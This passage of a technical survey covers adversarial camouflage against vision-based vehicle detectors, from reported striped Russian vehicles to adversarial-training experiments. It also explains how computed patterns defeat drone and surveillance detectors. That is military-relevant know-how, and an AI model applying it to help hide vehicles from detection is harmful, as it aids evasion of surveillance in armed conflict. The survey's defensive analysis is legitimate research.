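The attack transferred poorly between sensors. The daytime infrared pattern reduced precision by 39% on infrared images taken at night and by 29% on visible-light images. A pattern computed for visible light reduced it by only 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. Each set had its own trained detector, so the change of detector may partly explain why the patterns were less effective on other sets.

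This supports using two kinds of sensor against camouflage as well, though only indirectly. A painted pattern should be even less effective in infrared, because an infrared camera mostly records heat and may hardly register the colours. An opponent could use materials that also change the vehicle's heat signature, but the same surface would then have to fool both detectors.

Military researchers are also interested in painted and printed patterns. Hübner and Schwegmann (2025), in *Generating Adversarial Patches for Physical Camouflage*, reviewed ways of computing patches to hide military equipment from automated surveillance. The practical difficulties they named include physical constraints and changing environments. The same conference volume, *Target and Background Signatures XI* (2025), edited by Stein and Hogervorst, lists a paper on the size and positioning of patches. A companion volume,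 *Artificial Intelligence for Security and Defence Applications III* (2025), edited by Kuijf, Prabhu and Yitzhaky, lists one on "anti-AI camouflage" for naval vessels.

An army would also want a pattern that it can produce with ordinary military paint. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) fixes a palette of realistic colours and optimises only the positions of a set of seed points. Each spot on the surface takes the colour of its nearest seed. The resulting patterns look like the angular "splinter" camouflage that armies already use, and they reduced detection by several modern detectors. But the tests were on people, so they don't show how well the patterns would hide a vehicle.

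PhyCamo's data on tanks, which the next section covers, seem to be the only public measurements of how well a computed full-body camouflage hides a military vehicle. Armed forces may have run unpublished tests of their own.

### Striped vehicles in Ukraine

In early June 2026, several news outlets reported that Russian forces had painted some military vehicles in bold stripes. In *Zebra Trucks*, written for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Chapple (2026) compared the patterns to the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. Experts told Chapple that the stripes were meant to confuse the AI systems of Ukrainian drones. Novinky.cz gave the same purpose in *Rusové bojují proti ukrajinským dronům kamufláží à la zebra* (2026), citing the military news site The War Zone.

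The striped vehicles are therefore well reported, but their effect is a matter of opinion. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint may work better than many people realize, because the vehicles no longer resemble the images used to train the detector, but that no particular paint job would work for long. Ukrainian drone operators quoted by the Slovak broadcaster ta3 in *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026) dismissed the stripes as a visual trick with no real influence on the fighting. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, noted that many doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions.

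Both views could be true, because stripes could lower a detector's score while a person watching the video still sees a truck. The paint would then matter only when the drone has to find or follow its target without a person's help. None of these reports gives detection rates or compares losses of striped and plain vehicles.

Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone computed the stripes against a detector, so they are closer to the random textures in the simulator tests than to FCA or RAUCA. Those textures had little effect on some detectors and a large effect on others. Humphreys's explanation fits this kind of effect and also suggests that the paint might stop working once Ukrainian developers have enough pictures of striped trucks to add to the training data. A computed camouflage would be harder to counter this way, because an attacker who captured a drone and extracted the retrained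 detector's weights could compute a new pattern against it.

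## What training on rendered camouflage achieves

Rendered-camouflage training adds images of vehicles with adversarial textures to the detector's training set. Experiments on related tasks suggest that this works if the defender keeps recomputing the pattern as the model learns. Training on a single finished pattern gave no visible protection against a different one. Published results for vehicle detectors are too limited to show whether this holds for them too.

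### Finished and recomputed textures

The simplest approach is to collect a library of finished camouflages $T_1,\dots,T_N$, render them on a car in many situations and add the images to the training set:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(I(T_j,c)),\,y_c\big)\Big]$$

Here $I(T,c)$ is the finished image of the car with texture $T$ in viewing situation $c$, including the background, and $y_c$ is the correct answer for that image. The textures never change, so the detector can lower its loss just by learning to recognise these $N$ patterns. If one of them has a purple blotch on the door, the detector may learn that such a blotch means "car", which won't help when an opponent paints the door differently.

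Adversarial training instead recomputes the texture against the detector as it learns:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(I(T,c)),\,y_c\big)\Big]$$

The inner problem is the camouflage attack, written as raising the loss instead of lowering a score. If there are several vehicles, the defender solves the inner problem for each one and averages the results.

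In the patch training described earlier, the maximum was inside the average, because the program computed a new patch for every photograph. A car has only one coat of paint, so the attacker has to choose $T$ before knowing where the camera will be. For any detector,

$$\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[L(T,c)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\max_{T}L(T,c)\big],$$

where $L(T,c)$ is short for the loss above. A defender who computed a new texture for every image would be training against the right-hand side, which is at least as strong as any real paint job. That errs on the side of caution, but it may also demand more than the detector can learn.

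One round of training for one car might go as follows:

1. The program starts with random colours or a texture kept from an earlier round, and picks a batch of camera positions, lighting conditions and backgrounds.
2. As in an ordinary camouflage attack, it renders the car in each situation and changes the texture by one step to raise the average loss.
3. It repeats this several times with new situations, while the detector's weights stay fixed.
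4. It then keeps the texture fixed, renders the car in more situations, mixes these images with ordinary photographs, and updates the weights to lower the loss.

The rendering program sets the car's position, so nobody has to draw the correct bounding boxes by hand. The ordinary photographs should include some without vehicles, or the detector may learn to report a car wherever there is a garish surface.

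### What the training costs

Suppose the program makes 10 texture updates per round and averages each over 16 views. Each weight update then requires 160 passes, where a pass means rendering one image and running the detector forwards and backwards on it. If the weight update itself uses 16 images, the round takes 176 passes, 11 times as many as ordinary training.

Patch training with ten improvements per patch also takes 11 times as many passes, but it needs no rendering. Those passes produce 16 patches, each fitted to its own photograph, while the same number of passes in the rendered version produces one texture that has been improved only ten times.

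Ten steps starting from random colours are unlikely to produce strong camouflage. Zhou and colleagues went through 40,960 images five times to compute a single RAUCA texture. That is 204,800 passes, or 1,280 times as many as in the example. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* used 60,000 passes (20,000 images, three times each) on one high-end graphics card. Lyu and colleagues went through 2,500 samples ten times, although each sample for their multi-camera models may contain several images. Repeating the full RAUCA computation before each of 10,000 weight updates would take about two billion passes.

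The defender can avoid most of this by keeping the texture from one round to the next. In the example, a single texture would get 1.6 million passes over 10,000 rounds, about eight times as many as RAUCA used. Dividing those passes among 100 textures would add variety, but each texture would get only 16,000, fewer than any of the three attacks used. So for a fixed amount of computation, the defender has to trade off the strength of the textures against their variety.

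Each new vehicle may also require work on the renderer. For one new vehicle, Zhou and colleagues produced 73,728 images to train the part of their renderer that adds light and fog, and another 65,536 to test it. Starting from a network already trained on other vehicles cut the number of training rounds from 26 to 5 for an Audi A2 and from 51 to 10 for a Nissan Patrol. A defender covering twenty kinds of vehicle would still need a 3D model and a set of images for each.

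Several shortcuts reduce the cost of the texture updates, but each gives something up.

The most obvious way to reduce the number of passes is to average over fewer views. With one view per update instead of 16, the example would need only 10 passes. However, *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (2025) shows that updating a texture from one view at a time could make the loss swing up and down. Combining and reweighting the gradients from several views gave a smoother descent and a lower final loss.

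The defender can also update the texture and the detector's weights from the same backward pass, as PBCAT did with its patches. This avoids separate passes for the texture, but the texture is then updated only once before the detector changes.

A third option is to use two-dimensional images instead of a three-dimensional car model. The defender could paste a flat picture of a car into a street scene, which needs no detailed model but leaves out curved panels and most viewing directions. An image generator could also repaint vehicles in real photographs, as *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* does for its attack. This keeps the scenes real, but the generator can't show the same coat of paint from several sides.

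Training on a library of finished renders takes the least compute of the shortcuts because it needs no texture updates, but it no longer prepares the detector for an attacker who adapts.

### Five checks and four experiments

A trained detector will nearly always do better on the camouflage from its own training set. To find out whether the training would protect it against an opponent, researchers need to check five other things:

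- **A new method.** The detector should withstand camouflage from an attack that the defender didn't train on.
- **A new vehicle.** It should find camouflaged vehicles that were not in the training set.
- **A recomputed attack.** It should withstand camouflage computed against its own trained weights.
- **Real photographs.** The protection should carry over from rendered images to painted objects in front of a real camera.
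- **Ordinary scenes.** The detector should still find unpainted vehicles and shouldn't raise more false alarms.

Most recent papers on rendered camouflage optimise textures against detectors with fixed weights and don't then train the detectors. Four experiments come closest to rendered-camouflage training, and two of them involved vehicle or object detectors. In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) trained a driving detector on stored renders of an adversarial vehicle. In *PhyCamo*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report training detectors with their own camouflage.

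The other two involved different tasks. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trained models that use a single image to estimate distance. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained image classifiers on hard-to-recognise views of objects.

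| Trained model | New method | New object | Recomputed attack | Real photographs | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving detector, stored renders | Not tested | Unclear | Not reported | Rendered vehicle in real scenes | Passed |
| Detectors trained with PhyCamo | Not in main paper | Not in main paper | Not in main paper | Not in main paper | Not in main paper |
| Depth estimator | Passed | Partly passed | Passed | Pictures, no scores | Passed |
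| Classifier, difficult views | Passed | Passed | Apparently passed | Small gains | Passed |

The last column covers only accuracy. None of the main papers reports false alarms separately, and they don't apply to depth estimators or classifiers. The models that did best on the recomputed attack are the least related to vehicle detection.

### Stored renders of one vehicle

Li, Lian and Chen attacked detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around objects in driving photographs. They built a vehicle as a neural radiance field, a network that stores the colour and density of every point in a space and can draw the object from any side. They optimised the vehicle's texture to lower the detector's confidence in every object in the scene, so it could hide the cars around it as well as itself, a broader aim than is usual for camouflage.

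They judged that recomputing the vehicle during training would take too much computation, so they saved many renders of one finished vehicle and pasted them into 30% of the training images. The table gives mean average precision on the test photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Training with stored renders |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| With the vehicle from training | 0.132 | 0.181 |
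| With a different adversarial vehicle | – | 0.130 |

The training recovered about 42% of the detection score lost to the camouflaged vehicle the detector had seen in training. It appears not to have helped against a different example made by the same method. That comparison uses the ordinary detector's score of 0.132 on the first example, because there is no score for it on the second. The researchers attribute this to training on a fixed example and suggest that future work try the full two-level training.

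Even the gain on the familiar vehicle is hard to interpret. In a separate test, pasting in a vehicle with no adversarial texture still lowered precision from 0.307 to 0.234, compared with 0.132 for the fully adversarial one. The pasted vehicle covered other objects, and detecting it counted as a false alarm because the test labels had no box for it. If the training labels left it out too, part of the gain may come from the detector learning to ignore the vehicle, whereas a defender wants it detected.

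On unaltered photographs, the detector trained on rendered camouflage scored 0.007 higher than the ordinary detector, which scored 0.248. This is encouraging, but BEVDet, which had the same score under attack as the ordinary detector, reached 0.307 on unaltered photographs in the main comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the gain carries little weight.

A library with only one camouflage is the weakest version of this approach. Metzen and colleagues did much better with 1,000 stored patches than with one, but they kept improving the patches throughout training, so their result doesn't show whether a large library of finished camouflages would be enough.

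### Depth estimation with a flat board

A depth estimator predicts how far away each point in an image is, and an attacker can make a car look farther away than it is. Cheng, Liang and colleagues first considered altering three-dimensional objects during training, but judged this difficult because it would need an accurate simulator and renderer. They also had no true distances to train on, so the model might have learned to make stable but wrong predictions.

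They therefore used a flat board showing a picture of a car, sized to match the rear of the real one. The program pasted the board into street scenes at a distance of 5 to 10 m and turned it by up to 30° either way. It then searched for the change to the picture that most increased the estimated distance. It could change at most a tenth of the pixels, but to any colour.

To train the model without true distances, the program used pairs of neighbouring video frames. It rebuilt one frame from the other, using the model's estimated distances to calculate how far each pixel should shift. If the alteration had made those estimates wrong, the car came out distorted, and the program changed the model's weights to reduce the distortion.

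In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) extended these tests and computed new attacks against each trained model. The table shows how far, on average, the attacks shifted the Monodepth2 model's estimate of the distance to the object. For the noise-trained model, training changed every pixel of the object by up to 10% of the brightness range.

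| Attack on the object | Ordinary training | Noise training | Training on strong changes to 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong changes to 10% of pixels | 6.08 m | 0.82 m | 0.25 m |
| Strong changes to 20% | 8.83 m | 2.33 m | 0.34 m |
| Strong changes to 33% | 9.99 m | 4.32 m | 0.52 m |
| Noise of up to 10% on every pixel | 11.68 m | 1.38 m | 1.53 m |
| Patch covering 10% | 2.71 m | 0.40 m | 0.39 m |

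The protection held when the attacker changed more than three times as many pixels as in training. Wu and colleagues' face classifiers did much worse against enlarged square patches, possibly because a square patch leaves the rest of the object intact, whereas the altered pixels here could lie anywhere on it. PBCAT also gained much of its protection against textures by breaking its patches into pieces. But the tasks are very different, and even the largest of these attacks left two-thirds of the picture unchanged, far more than a full-body camouflage does.

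The model also did better on objects that it had not trained on, though not as well as on the black SUV used in training:

| Object | Ordinary training | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Black SUV (used in training) | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Blue sedan | 4.26 m | 0.65 m |
| White sedan | 4.26 m | 1.41 m |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m |

The remaining error on new objects was about three to seven times as large as on the black SUV. A defender would therefore probably want many vehicles in the training set, which makes the effort of fitting a renderer to each one important.

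Turning the board during training made little difference. When the board always faced the camera in training, the attack on 10% of the pixels shifted the estimated distance by 0.27 m, compared with 0.25 m when the board turned by up to 30°. This suggests that a model can cope with moderately slanted patterns without seeing them in training. The result may not hold for vehicles, because a board has no curved panels and the tests never showed its edge or back.

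Fine-tuning an existing model took about 10 hours on one graphics card, and training from scratch took about 70. Fine-tuning raised the model's average error on ordinary street scenes from 2.13 m to 2.16 m. The model trained from scratch resisted strong attacks better, but its average error on ordinary scenes was 2.47 m.

Cheng, Han and colleagues also drove a real car with a printed patch on its rear. The ordinary model's depth map had a hole where the patch was, but the adversarially trained model's did not. They show this only in pictures, without measuring the error, so the test supports the digital results but doesn't show how much of the protection carried over to a real car.

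### Training on difficult views

In the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, the objects keep their normal surface and the "attacker" controls the camera. The training problem otherwise has the same two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\,L\big(f_\theta(R_i(v)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda H(p_i)\Big]$$

$R_i(v)$ is a rendering of object $i$ from camera position $v$, and $p_i$ is a probability distribution over camera positions. The entropy $H(p_i)$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the search could settle on a single bad view, and the classifier would learn only that one.

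The program describes each distribution as a mixture of 15 bell curves. It draws 100 camera positions, renders the object from each, and shifts the curves towards the positions where the classifier performs worst. It does this 50 times for every object at the start, which takes 5,000 renders per object. After that, it updates the distributions for only some of the objects in each pass through the training data, with ten more steps each. The program can also use one object's distribution for another object of the same class, because difficult views tend to be similar within a class.

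These shortcuts matter because the earlier search method, ViewFool, took 8 hours per object on one graphics card, while the new one took 3 minutes. For 900 training objects, that is 300 days compared with 45 hours. Most of the stored distributions are slightly out of date at any given time, but the researchers accept this because each distribution covers many difficult views and so stays useful for a while.

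They trained on 900 synthetic objects from 100 classes and kept one object per class for testing. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), a longer version of the work, compares the method with ways of adding rendered views that take less compute. The table gives accuracy for two classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

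| Training images | ResNet-50, difficult views | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, difficult views | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 9.0% | 85.6% | 29.1% | 92.9% |
| Plus common views | 19.3% | 85.8% | 46.5% | 92.8% |
| Plus random views | 33.5% | 85.8% | 67.3% | 92.8% |
| Plus recomputed difficult views | 59.6% | 85.7% | 83.1% | 92.6% |

Random views, without any search, gave about half of the full improvement for ResNet-50 and about 70% for ViT-B/16. If textures behave similarly, a defender could get much of the benefit just by training on cars with random paint. Tests of rendered-camouflage training should therefore include a detector trained on random textures, to show what the recomputation adds.

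Ruan and colleagues warn that training with a narrow attack leads to overfitting, because the classifier learns to resist only that attack. Their figures suggest that the effect was modest. When they trained ResNet-50 with the older search, which uses a single bell curve, its accuracy against the new search was 58.8%, less than a point below that of the classifier trained with the new search. Against the older search, the gap was larger, with 55.1% for the classifier trained with the older search and 59.8% for the other. They also describe an earlier experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, in which training on rendered views improved robustness only for objects in the training set. The newer training may have carried over to new objects because it used more varied views and objects.

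Accuracy rose much less on frames from videos of real objects, by between 0.5 points for shoes and 5.5 points for cameras, compared with about 50 points on the difficult rendered views. Most of the video frames presumably showed the objects from ordinary angles, where accuracy had less room to improve. Still, a large improvement on rendered images doesn't guarantee a large one on real images.

### PhyCamo and the advice to train on RAUCA

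PhyCamo is the closest of the four to the military case, because it attacks models of a car, a tank and a pedestrian. It uses a differentiable renderer and lowers the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. It also makes the detector's internal features more like those for an empty scene and less like those for the unpainted vehicle.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that adversarial training with PhyCamo makes detectors more robust. In the paper itself, they give no scores for the trained detectors and don't say whether they recomputed the camouflage after training, referring readers to an online supplement for the details. The claim is plausible, since nearly any detector should improve on a pattern it has trained on, but readers can't tell from the main paper whether the improvement extends to other patterns.

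The tank results are also in the supplement, and the main paper's tables cover only the car. For the tank, the main paper describes only the data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected 900 images of a tank model at five sizes, from six directions and in five pitch ranges.

The car results do show why it matters whether the attack was recomputed against the trained detector. A PhyCamo texture computed against Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 99.9% against Deformable DETR but only 36.7% against YOLOv5, while a texture computed against YOLOv5 itself succeeded in 96.7% of images. A YOLOv5 detector trained on camouflage would therefore appear to resist the Faster R-CNN texture in most images even if the training had done nothing.

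In the impact statement of their RAUCA paper, Zhou and colleagues suggest adversarial training with their camouflage to counter misuse of the attack. They did not test this, and their experiments used only detectors with ordinary training. A defender who followed this advice literally and added the published RAUCA texture to the training images would be training on a single finished pattern. Li, Lian and Chen also trained their detector on one such pattern, and it did no better against a different adversarial vehicle than a detector without adversarial training had done against the original vehicle.
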